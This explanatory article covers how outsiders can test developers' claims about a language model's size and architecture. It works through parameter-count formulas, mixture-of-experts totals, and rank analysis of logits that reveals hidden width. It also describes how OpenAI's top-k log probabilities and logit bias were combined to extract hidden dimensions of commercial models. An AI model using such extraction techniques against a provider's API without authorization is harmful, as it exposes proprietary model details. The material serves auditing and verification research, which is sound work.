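# Checking a developer's claims about model size and architecture from the model's outputs

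## What a size or architecture claim says, and what outsiders can observe

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes, for every possible next piece of text, the probability that it follows. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Some developers publish this count along with the parameters (also called weights), so anyone can download the model and count them. Others sell access through an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts a customer's text and sends back the model's reply. These developers may keep the count secret, or state it without giving the public a way to check it.

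A customer of such a service can still learn about the model from its replies, the time they take, their price and sometimes the probabilities of their tokens. Since 2024 researchers have used such observations to work out parts of the structure of models whose weights they could not inspect. The main reason for wanting a parameter count, as Nikolić (2026) writes in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, is that nobody can otherwise tell whether one model beats another because of a better algorithm, better data or simply more parameters.

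### The parts that a parameter count adds up

Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of d numbers for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token of the prompt. From then on, the model represents each position in the text as a vector of d numbers, where d is called the hidden dimension, or width.

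The vectors pass through L layers in sequence, where L is the model's depth. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part uses four matrices (query, key, value and output) to mix in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, expanding the vector to a greater length and then compressing it back to length d. After the last layer, an output matrix with V rows and d columns turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

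Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, give a formula for the total number of parameters P in a model built like Meta's LLaMA family, the predominant design:

P = 2Vd + L(2 + 2k + 3f)d² + (2L + 1)d

The term 2Vd covers the embedding and output matrices, assuming the model stores them separately. Inside the bracket, the 2 stands for the query and output matrices of the attention part, each of size d × d. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and the key and value matrices are smaller because several query heads can share one set of keys and values. The factor k is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads. The feed-forward part has three matrices, and f is the length of its expanded vector divided by d. The last term is the number of scaling factors that keep the vectors in a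 steady numerical range, with two sets per layer and one at the end.

Meta's Llama 3 8B makes a convenient example. In a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, d is 4,096, L is 32 and V is 128,256. The model has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so k is 1/4. Its feed-forward vectors have 14,336 entries, so f is 3.5. The terms come to:

- embedding and output matrices: 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 = 1,050,673,152
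- layers: 32 × (2 + 0.5 + 10.5) × 4,096² = 6,979,321,856
- scaling factors: 65 × 4,096 = 266,240

The sum is 8,030,261,248 parameters, or 8.03 billion. The layers contain 87% of them, and the feed-forward matrices make up about four fifths of each layer. The layer term grows with the square of the width d, so overestimating the width by 10% overestimates that term by 21%, even if the depth is right.

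The example also shows that "8B" alone is ambiguous, because a developer who left out the two vocabulary matrices could truthfully quote 7 billion for the same model. Both conventions are in use. NVIDIA's *qwen3 235b a22b*, a page about a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 235 billion parameters in total and 234 billion "non-embedding" parameters. It also lists 22 billion "activated" parameters for the same model, and that difference is too large to be explained by whether embeddings are counted.

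### Total and active parameters

In a dense model such as Llama 3 8B, every token passes through all the matrices of every layer. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small matrix, called the router, that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. A developer can therefore add experts without much increasing the computation per token. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token.

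Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe such a model, Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral. It has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. In its other dimensions it is nearly a twin of Llama 3 8B, with the same width, depth, head counts and feed-forward length, and a smaller vocabulary of 32,000. (Terminology varies here: the Mixtral configuration has d under the name "dim" and uses "hidden_dim" for the feed-forward length of 14,336.)

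Mixtral's parameter count can be calculated by multiplying the feed-forward part of the formula by eight and adding the routers. The experts contribute 45.10 billion parameters, attention 1.34 billion, the vocabulary matrices 0.26 billion and the routers about one million, for a total of 46.70 billion. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) also gives 46.7 billion. The total is lower than the 8 × 7 = 56 billion that the name suggests because the experts share the attention and vocabulary matrices. Counting two experts instead of eight gives 12.88 billion, which Mistral rounds to 13 billion. Treating Mixtral as a dense model and putting its width, depth and vocabulary into the original formula would give 7.24 billion, less than a sixth of the true total.

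So a correct measurement of d is compatible with very different total parameter counts. The models below all have d = 4,096. The figures for LLaMA-MoE, Jamba and the largest model come from *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024), and those for the largest model also come from its developers' paper, *DeepSeekMoE* (2024).

| Model | Layers | Experts used per token | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) |
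|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE | 32 | 2 of 16 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | dense | 8.03 | 8.03 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 2 of 8 | 13 | 46.7 |
| Jamba | 32 | 2 of 16 | 12 | 52 |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | 62 | 16 of 132 | 22 | 144.6 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than twenty. Knowing the depth too would not help much, since the survey also lists a 64-expert model from 2021 with the same width and the same 32 layers but 143 billion parameters.

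Width is more informative if the developer has also said that the model is dense. With Llama 3 8B's proportions, each layer at d = 4,096 holds 218 million parameters, so a dense model with 70 billion parameters would need about 316 layers. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger model, has 94 layers. An outsider who measured d = 4,096 in a model sold as "dense, 70 billion" would have good reason to doubt either that it is dense or that it has 70 billion parameters.

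Total and active parameters also affect different observations. Jiang and colleagues note that the amount of computation depends on the active count, while the memory needed to serve the model depends on the total. Response time is therefore evidence mainly about active parameters. What a model has memorised can indicate only a lower bound on the total because, Nikolić reasons, a prediction that uses only some of the experts cannot reflect more capacity than a dense model of the same total size would have.

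### From scores to probabilities

The most precise evidence about architecture comes from the last step of the computation. Call the final vector h, with d entries, and the output matrix W. The model computes

z = Wh

and the V entries of z are the logits, one unnormalised score per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

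p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The log probability (logprob) of a token is the logarithm of p_i, which equals z_i minus the logarithm of that sum. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log probability is the token's logit minus 2.41, so the gaps between tokens are unchanged. Someone who has every log probability for a prompt therefore knows every logit except for a constant shift shared by all tokens.

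Many APIs also let the customer set a temperature, a number by which the service divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely by shrinking the gaps between logits. This loses no information if the customer knows the temperature, because they can reverse the scaling.

Logits reveal something about the architecture because the output matrix W has far more rows than columns. In Llama 3 8B, 4,096 numbers determine 128,256 logits. However many prompts a user sends, the resulting logit vectors all lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. With enough complete vectors, a user can count the dimensions of that space.

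### What an API returns

The provider decides how much of this the customer sees. The fullest access is to the complete logits, V numbers for each position. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine has this access and can derive from it everything a more restricted user sees.

The next level of access down is an API that returns only top-k logprobs, the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens, but also accepts a logit bias, an instruction to raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Together these options come close to full access. If a user lowers the logit of a token outside the top k, the visible tokens gain a little probability, and the user can calculate from the size of the gain how probable the lowered token was. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary yields the whole vector. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's and one token per query, a single vector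 takes more than 128,000 queries. Ellis and colleagues recount that two groups, led by Carlini and by Finlayson, recovered hidden dimensions this way in 2024, and that major providers have since removed or restricted logit bias.

According to Ellis and colleagues, providers that still return probabilities usually return one logprob per generated token. The service draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and reports the log probability of that token alone. The user can no longer choose which token's log probability to see. To compare the same set of tokens across many prompts, the user has to keep sampling until every token in the set has come up under every prompt.

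At the least revealing level, the user sees only the text of the reply and can time its arrival. Nikolić uses only the text, giving models fragments of famous books and checking whether they produce the next word. Timing is harder for a provider to withhold, since any customer can measure the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the reply. That delay depends on the model's width and depth, but also on the provider's hardware, software and numerical precision, none of which the customer knows.

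Hidden dimension is a whole number that can be computed directly from the logits, so a user with clean and complete logit vectors may recover it exactly. Depth and parameter count can't be computed this way. Outsiders have to infer them from a statistical relationship fitted on open models, and the scatter in that fit makes their estimates uncertain.

### Exact figures, ranges and bounds

Developers' claims vary in precision. Mistral's figure of 46.7 billion parameters is exact, up to rounding. A developer might instead give a range, such as 100 to 200 billion, or a bound, such as "under 10 billion". A description of the architecture is also an exact claim, and the easiest kind to detect if false, because its parts must agree. If a developer publishes the width, depth, vocabulary size, head counts and number of experts, anyone can calculate the parameter count and compare it with the stated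 total without querying the model.

Refuting a claim of "at most 50 billion" parameters requires a lower bound on the true size that exceeds 50 billion, and refuting "at least 500 billion" requires an upper bound below 500 billion. Nikolić's methods yield lower bounds. For MiMo-V2-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with a listed size of 1,000 billion, the lower bound is 111 billion. That result would refute a claim of 50 billion but not a claim of 200 billion or 1,000 billion. Evidence of this sort can therefore expose a developer who understates a model's size, but not one who overstates it.

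Estimating an unknown size is also a different task from testing a stated one. Nikolić distinguishes between estimating a model's parameter count from queries and deciding whether one model is larger than another by more than a chosen margin. The second is close to testing a claim. If a developer states 30 billion parameters, a tester can check whether the developer's model is larger than an open model with 45 billion. Nikolić includes a margin because a difference between 30 and 32 billion parameters has little practical consequence, while gaps of 40% or 60% affect how one should read a performance comparison, and the same reasoning applies to testing a claim.

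Testing a claimed size can therefore tolerate more error than estimating the size. When Nikolić held out each of 19 dense open models in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate fell between half and twice the true figure. If the same error applies to an unknown dense model estimated at 100 billion parameters, its true size could be anywhere from 50 to 200 billion. That range is too wide to show how large the model is, but it is enough to contradict a stated size of 20 billion. A stated size of 120 billion would pass, but so would 60 or 190 billion, so passing means only that the evidence does not contradict the claim. The factor of two also comes from only 19 models, which is little reason to trust it for a model from a developer with unusual methods.

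A tester's second advantage is knowing what to look for. To estimate the parameter count of an unknown model, Ellis and colleagues must supply values for k and f, and they use those of Llama 3 8B when they have no record for the model. Someone testing a full architecture claim can use the declared values to predict the hidden dimension and how delay should grow with prompt length, then compare both with what the API returns.

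### Reasons to misstate a size, or to keep quiet

A provider could profit from overstating a model's size, because customers know that larger models cost more to serve, so a higher price seems justified. A provider who secretly serves a smaller model under a larger one's name also saves on computation. A developer could instead understate size to look more skilled, since the smaller of two models with equal scores is better engineered. Understating size also hides how much the service costs to run and, where a legal duty depends on size, could keep a model below the threshold.

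A developer can benefit from choosing which parameter count to report without stating anything false. Jiang and colleagues stress that Mixtral uses five times fewer active parameters than Meta's Llama 2 70B. They add that its memory use depends on its total parameter count, which is 47 billion, or two thirds that of the Meta model. A size claim that doesn't specify which count it means is hardly testable.

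A developer's simplest option is not to disclose its model's parameter count. Nikolić sees strong commercial incentives for this, because outsiders who don't know the count can't check what the developer's systems cost to run. Several developers were already withholding counts in 2025, when the *Qwen3 Technical Report* compared Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model with its rivals. The report lists 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek's R1, but only a dash for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

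Nikolić's lists from 2026 show much the same division, which is more between open and closed models than between companies. The open mixture-of-experts models with known total parameter counts include Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (1,000 billion each), Z.ai's GLM-5 (744 billion), Mistral Large (675 billion), DeepSeek V3.1 (670 billion) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion). The 21 closed models, whose sizes Nikolić could only bound, come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Google and Alibaba have models of both kinds. Google gives sizes for its open Gemma models but not for Gemini, and Alibaba gives a size for an open Qwen3.5 model (397 billion) but not for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. The lists stop at models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so they don't show what these companies disclosed about their releases later in 2026.

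On these lists, only the models whose weights anyone can download and count have a stated size. For these models, outsiders only need to check whether a provider that advertises one is really serving it. The closed models have no stated size to test, so outsiders have to estimate one, which is harder.

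## Reading the hidden dimension from complete output vectors

A tester who can see the logit of every token can find a model's hidden dimension d by counting. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed how at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits, so both groups rebuilt them with the help of logit bias. The counting is the same wherever the logits come from. Its accuracy is easiest to judge on open models, because anyone can look up their true hidden dimension.

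### Why the outputs fill only d dimensions

In the formula z = Wh, the output matrix W multiplies the final vector h, also called the final hidden state. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means adding up the matrix's columns in amounts given by the vector's entries:

z = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Here w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. The prompt affects only the coefficients h₁ to h_d, so every logit vector the model can produce is a weighted sum of the same d columns.

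Suppose a tester sends n prompts and puts the n logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. Every column of Q is a linear combination of the d columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most d, regardless of which prompts the tester sends or how many.

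The rank equals d only if the columns of W are linearly independent and the final hidden states span d dimensions. Carlini and colleagues consider it very unlikely that either condition fails, because the hidden states for all prompts, or the columns of W, would have to lie exactly in a space of fewer than d dimensions.

The proof uses only the last step of the computation. As Finlayson and colleagues note, any neural network could produce h. The bound therefore applies to both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but for the same reason, the rank contains no information about depth or the number of experts.

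A small example shows what a tester would see. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a model with d = 2, whose output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Suppose three prompts lead to the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 5). The logits are then:

- first prompt: (2, 1, 3, 3)
- second prompt: (1, 2, 3, 0)
- third prompt: (4, 5, 9, 3)

The third vector is the first plus twice the second. A tester can discover this from the logits without knowing W or the hidden states. If the third vector is a times the first plus b times the second, the first two tokens give 2a + b = 4 and a + 2b = 5, so a = 1 and b = 2. These values correctly predict logits of 9 and 3 for the remaining two tokens. With a model of width 3 or more, these predictions would almost always be wrong.

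### Log probabilities instead of logits

The constant shift between logits and log probabilities differs from prompt to prompt, and this slightly disturbs the pattern. In the example, the log probabilities are:

- first prompt: (−1.92, −2.92, −0.92, −0.92)
- second prompt: (−2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44)
- third prompt: (−5.03, −4.03, −0.03, −6.03)

The first vector plus twice the second is now (−6.80, −5.80, −1.80, −7.80), which is 1.77 too low for every token. This uniform shift adds one direction in which the vectors can differ, so a matrix of log probabilities can have rank d + 1, as Ellis and colleagues also point out.

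The tester can remove the extra direction by subtracting from each vector its own average. Statisticians who study proportions call this the centred log-ratio transform:

clr(p)_i = log p_i − (1/V) Σ_j log p_j

Adding a constant to every entry raises the average by the same constant, so subtracting the average cancels it. Centred log probabilities are therefore identical to centred logits. In the example they are (−0.25, −1.25, 0.75, 0.75), (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5) and (−1.25, −0.25, 3.75, −2.25), and the third is again exactly the first plus twice the second.

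Centring the output vectors is equivalent to subtracting each column's average from that column of W. The centred vectors are linear combinations of the d resulting columns, so their rank is still at most d. The rank can fall to d − 1, but only if some hidden state would raise all logits equally, because centring removes that direction. Carlini and colleagues subtract the logit of one reference token instead of the average, which also removes the constant.

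### Counting the dimensions

Solving for the multipliers by hand is impractical with thousands of prompts, so the standard tool is the singular value decomposition. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each weighted by a non-negative number called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

On a computer, almost none of them are exactly zero. Models calculate with numbers of limited precision, often 16 bits, and the small rounding errors in the logits don't respect the low-dimensional pattern. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the point where the singular values drop from sizeable to tiny:

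1. Choose a number n that is larger than d could plausibly be, and send n random prompts.
2. Collect the n complete logit vectors in a matrix.
3. Compute the singular values and sort them from largest to smallest, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_n.
4. Find the position i at which the ratio σ_i / σ_{i+1} is largest, and report i as the width.

The singular values of the toy matrix are 12.74, 2.38 and 0. If an error changes the 4 in the third vector to 4.01, the third singular value becomes about 0.004. The first ratio is then 5.4 and the second about 640, so the procedure still returns 2.

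The rule uses ratios because singular values within the signal can differ greatly in size. In the example, the first two differ by 10.4 and the last two by only 2.4, so a rule based on differences would have returned 1.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. When they sent fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value was sizeable and they could not identify the width. When they sent more, the number of sizeable values stopped growing. Finlayson and colleagues add outputs until this number, the rank, stops increasing, and find that about 1,000 more outputs than the width is enough.

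### Why d + 1 tokens are enough

The tester doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary. Logits for only m tokens use only m rows of W, and the shortened logit vectors are still linear combinations of d shortened columns. Carlini and colleagues note that the rank stays the same as long as m exceeds d, unless the chosen rows happen to have a lower rank, which is unlikely.

The method fails if m is less than or equal to d. Vectors with m entries can't have a rank above m, so the measured rank would reflect the tester's choice of m, and no drop would appear. A drop becomes possible when m is at least d + 1. For Llama 3 8B, that means 4,097 of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 3%. Using only this many tokens considerably reduces the number of API queries when each logit requires its own query.

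Centred log probabilities need one more token than that. If the tester centres over the m chosen tokens, each vector's entries add up to zero, so the last entry follows from the others and the rank can't exceed m − 1. With d + 1 tokens, the rank would be at most d even for a much wider model, so a test of a claimed width d could never fail. The minimum is d + 2, and a sensible tester would take a few hundred more.

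### Results on open models

Carlini and colleagues tested the procedure on six open models from three families: Pythia, OpenAI's GPT-2, and Meta's first-generation LLaMA. The last column gives the margins they reported.

| Model | Precision | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32-bit | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 32-bit | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 16-bit | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
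| Pythia 6.9B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 16-bit | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six readings differ from the true width by at most one. Carlini and colleagues also checked that they had found the right space as well as the right width. The singular value decomposition gives the output matrix W up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. When they solved for that matrix using the true weights, the remaining error per entry was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

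Finlayson and colleagues tested smaller Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 1,024, using single-token prompts. The singular values of every model dropped exactly at its true width.

Later work confirmed the mathematics but found that the largest-gap rule works under narrower conditions. With nearly complete logits, Ellis and colleagues found the same sharp drop in singular values, by several orders of magnitude. When they had only log probabilities of sampled tokens, the singular values declined smoothly and the rule no longer found the width. The near-perfect results in the table therefore apply to testers with complete or almost complete vectors.

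*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) extends the theory to an observer who knows only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. It proves that the d leading directions in a matrix of centred rankings approximately span the same space as the columns of W. The proof assumes that hidden states follow a normal distribution and that all logits vary equally and are only weakly correlated. Real models satisfy these assumptions at best roughly, so the theorem gives reason to expect that rankings contain this structure but does not guarantee that counting their dimensions gives the exact width.

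### Detecting the type of normalisation

Complete logits can also test a smaller claim, about whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Most models use one of these operations to rescale the hidden state just before the output matrix. LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which confines the vector to d − 1 dimensions. In the models that Carlini and colleagues surveyed, LayerNorm then adds a fixed learned vector, called a bias, which brings the rank of the outputs back to d.

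The tester can distinguish LayerNorm from RMSNorm by subtracting one prompt's logit vector from all the others. This cancels the bias, so the rank falls to d − 1 if the model uses LayerNorm and stays at d if it uses RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues found the expected difference in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. With 16-bit models, they had to subtract the average over all prompts instead of a single vector, and calculate that average in low precision.

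They worried that the method might be detecting biases rather than the type of normalization, because every open model in their survey that used RMSNorm had no biases. They therefore tested it on Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with biases, and the rank did not fall. One model is too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but Gopher-7B was the right one to try because its rank would have fallen if the method were detecting biases.

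### Dimensions that a model has but barely uses

GPT-2 Small is the exception in the table, with a reading 11 below its true width. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues collected the model's final hidden states for 10,000 prompts. At the default precision, these states spanned only 757 dimensions. When they repeated the calculation in 64-bit precision, the states spanned all 768, but the last dozen or so singular values were far smaller than the rest.

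The procedure had thus correctly measured the model's effective rank, the number of directions that stand out from rounding error. The developer's figure of 768 was also correct, so a test that required the two numbers to be equal would have rejected a true claim.

How common this is matters for any test of a stated width, and some evidence suggests it occurs mostly in small models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tracked the output matrices of Pythia models through training. In the smaller models, the singular values of W gradually became more equal, then abruptly became uneven, with one value far above the others. This did not happen in the larger models. They conclude that models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions tend to degenerate late in training.

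But singular values can be uneven without any of them vanishing. The Pythia models that Finlayson and colleagues measured belong to the same family and mostly the same range of widths, and the readings of their hidden dimensions were still exact. So not every small model loses dimensions the way GPT-2 Small lost 11.

Larger models could in principle leave dimensions unused if language didn't require them. Two studies seem to disagree about how many dimensions it requires. Godey and colleagues built tables of how often each token follows each four-token context in large text collections. Approximating these tables well took 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions, more than any of the models in the table above has. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, obtained a good approximation for about 84,000 text fragments with only 2,560 dimensions.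 This approximation matched the data much more closely than even the largest Pythia models did.

The two studies measured different things. Godey and colleagues approximated the probabilities directly, while Izzo approximated the logits and then applied the softmax, which can turn logits of low rank into probabilities of much higher rank. Izzo also leaves open whether the result would hold for many more fragments. Neither study establishes how many dimensions a trained model uses, so the direct measurements are better evidence. In the three widest models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the number of unused dimensions was too small to notice.

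A tester should also check what "effective dimension" means in other research. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports an effective dimensionality of 2,327 for vectors in a middle layer of Pythia 2.8B, which has a width of 2,560, and 2,000 for Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096. These figures describe middle layers, not the final hidden state, and don't indicate where the singular values of the logits would drop. Using them to estimate width would give about half the true value for Qwen3-8B.

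### Low rank across sequences of tokens

Language models have a second kind of low-rank structure, which is easy to confuse with the softmax bottleneck. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied matrices in which each row corresponds to the beginning of a text and each column to a possible continuation and a token that could follow it. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after that beginning and continuation. They used up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

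The softmax bottleneck places no limit of d on the rank of such a matrix. It limits the columns that belong to any single continuation, but each further continuation could add new directions. Golowich and colleagues nevertheless found that a matrix of low rank approximates the whole well. The singular values follow a power law,

σ_i ≈ C · i^(−α)

with α slightly above 1/2 for most models, and 0.536 for OLMo-7B, an open model. The value 1/2 is a dividing line because the quality of an approximation depends on the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out. Those squares shrink as i^(−2α), and their sum stays finite only if 2α is greater than 1. Above the line, a fixed number of dimensions can therefore achieve any desired accuracy, even as the matrix grows without limit.

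This structure doesn't reveal a model's width, because a power law declines smoothly, with no drop at d. Golowich and colleagues also found that different models share much of the same structure, so it seems to come more from language than from any one architecture. The structure develops during training, and α was only about 0.374 in an untrained OLMo-1B. The softmax bottleneck, by contrast, is present from the start because it follows from the shape of W.

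Each row of the matrix must contain the logits for one next token after one complete text. If the tester joins the outputs from several positions into one long row, the rank may exceed d, which would make an honest developer appear to have understated the model's width.

### Testing a stated width

The same test can check a developer's claim that the width d is d₀. In exact arithmetic, the result is decisive only if the rank of the logit matrix is greater than d₀. The model's output matrix must then have more than d₀ columns, so the claim is false.

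Showing that a stated width is too low takes less data than measuring the true width. Suppose a developer states 4,096 and the model's width is really 8,192. If the claim were true, a test with 4,300 prompts and 4,300 tokens would show a sharp drop after the 4,096th singular value. Instead, all 4,300 values are sizeable. The tester can rule out 4,096, but would need more than 8,192 prompts and more than 8,192 tokens to measure the true width.

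A rank below d₀ is harder to interpret. The model may be narrower than stated, or it may have dimensions it barely uses. The tester may also have used too few prompts or tokens, or prompts too similar to bring out all the directions. More data can rule out a shortage of prompts or tokens, since the rank stops rising once there are enough. It can't distinguish a narrower model from one with unused dimensions, because both produce the same logits.

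The rank test therefore works best against a developer who understates a model's width, just as Nikolić's lower bounds on parameter count work against understatement. It can still provide strong evidence of overstatement if the gap is large. If a developer states a width of 8,192 and the measured rank settles at 4,096, the claim can be true only if half of the model's dimensions have no visible effect on its outputs. That is mathematically possible, but the largest loss among the six open models was 11 dimensions out of 768, or 1.4%.

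A rank above d₀ can also have innocent explanations. Each corrupted output can add a dimension, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, so fifty of them could raise the rank by fifty. If the service splits requests between two models with different output matrices, the rank can reach the sum of their widths. A bias added to the logits raises the limit to d₀ + 1. The limit doesn't apply if the model doesn't compute its logits as a matrix times a hidden state. Finlayson and colleagues cite several architectures without a softmax bottleneck. A claim about width can be tested this way only if it includes the form of the output layer.

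Rounding can correct small deviations. Ellis and colleagues observe that widths are nearly always multiples of powers of two, so they round their estimates up to the next multiple of 128. This would correct GPT-2 Small's reading to 768 and Pythia 1.4B's to 2,048, but it would also change GPT-2 XL's reading from 1,599 to 1,664, when the true width is 1,600. When checking a stated width, it is safer to leave the reading unrounded and allow a tolerance of a few dimensions.

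### How often the test would reject a true claim

If a disclosure rule relied on this test, a developer would first ask how often it leads to false accusations. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Finlayson and colleagues report a false-positive rate for the largest-gap rule in their main results. Ellis and colleagues report the relative error of their own estimator on 32 models, which measures the size of its errors, not how often they would lead to a false accusation.

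The six open models allow a rough estimate of how often a tester would reject a true claim. If the tester rejected claims when the reading was more than two above the stated width, none of the six true claims would be rejected, since no central reading was above the true width. But with no errors in six trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. This limit is optimistic because it treats the models as independent, and they come from only three families. If the tester also rejected claims when the reading was more than two below the stated width, the true claim about GPT-2 Small would be rejected, an error rate of one in six.

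One problem with the gap rule is that it returns a number even when the data are inconclusive. Some ratio between neighbouring singular values has to be the largest, even if the tester sent too few prompts or noise has hidden the drop.

A formal rank test would start from the claim. If the true width is d₀, the measured matrix is the sum of a matrix of rank at most d₀ and some error. According to the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the squared distance from the measured matrix to the nearest matrix of rank d₀ is

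T = σ²_{d₀+1} + σ²_{d₀+2} + …

If the claim is true, T is no larger than the total squared error, because the error-free matrix has rank at most d₀ and its squared distance from the observed matrix equals that total. If no entry is wrong by more than e, the total is at most nme² for n prompts and m tokens. With 5,000 of each and errors of at most 0.001, the limit is 25. A T above the limit refutes the claim with no risk of a false positive, provided no error exceeds e.

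The tester will usually know only the typical size of the errors. Sending the same prompts repeatedly gives an estimate of the random part, but not of rounding that is the same each time. The tester can then simulate many matrices of rank d₀ with errors of that size and set the threshold so that T exceeds it in, say, 1% of the simulations. This gives a test with a stated error rate, though it can also fail to reject. Ellis and colleagues reviewed several existing ways of choosing a threshold between signal and noise and found that they assume a clear gap or two distinct groups of values. Complete logits normally provide such a gap, so these methods should be usable here.

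Repeating the measurement with fresh prompts would check whether the reading depends on the choice of prompts. The tester should draw separate sets of prompts rather than use the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples with replacement. Only about 63% of the prompts in a bootstrap sample are distinct, and duplicates add nothing to the rank. For a width of 4,096, a bootstrap sample of fewer than about 6,500 prompts would tend to contain fewer than 4,096 distinct ones, which alone would make the reading too low.

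A reading can be stable across repetitions without equaling the width. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports an effective rank of 2,523 for one attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across five different sets of 10 million tokens, even though the vectors have 4,096 entries. GPT-2 Small's reading of 757 was just as repeatable, with a margin of one. To judge how far a reading might fall below the stated width when the developer's claim is true, a tester would have to run the same procedure on many open models of similar design.

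## Measurements of commercial models through log probabilities and logit bias

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's API offered the two options a customer needs to rebuild complete logit vectors. One was the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which reached the company's main chat interface on 15 December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The other was logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI gives its range as −100, which usually blocks the token, to 100, which makes the service return only that token. Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues combined the two options to measure OpenAI models whose widths the company had never published.

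### Recovering logits with a reference token

The method works on one prompt at a time. The tester first sends the prompt without bias and records the most likely token as the reference token R. The tester then resends the prompt with a large bias B on k − 1 other tokens. These tokens rise to the top of the ranking, and R, still the most likely of the rest, takes the last visible place.

The log probability that the API returns for a biased token i is

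y_i = z_i + B − log S

where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, including the biased ones. For the reference token, which has no bias, it is

y_R = z_R − log S

The tester doesn't know S, but it is the same in both lines and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Every quantity on the right is known, so the formula gives each token's logit relative to R, which is all that can be learned from log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign for B, apparently by mistake. Finlayson and colleagues derive a version that agrees with the one above.

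Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens with logits 4, 3, 1, 0 and −1, and the API shows the top three log probabilities. Token 1 is the reference. With B = 10, two calls are enough:

| Biased tokens | Log probabilities of the biased tokens | Log probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | −0.127 and −2.127 | −9.127 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.316 and −1.316 | −6.316 |

For token 2, the formula gives −0.127 + 9.127 − 10 = −1, which is the true difference between logits of 3 and 4. It also gives the correct differences for the other three tokens, which are −3, −4 and −5. The log probability of token 1, the reference token, changes from one call to the next because S changes, so the tester needs to get it from every call.

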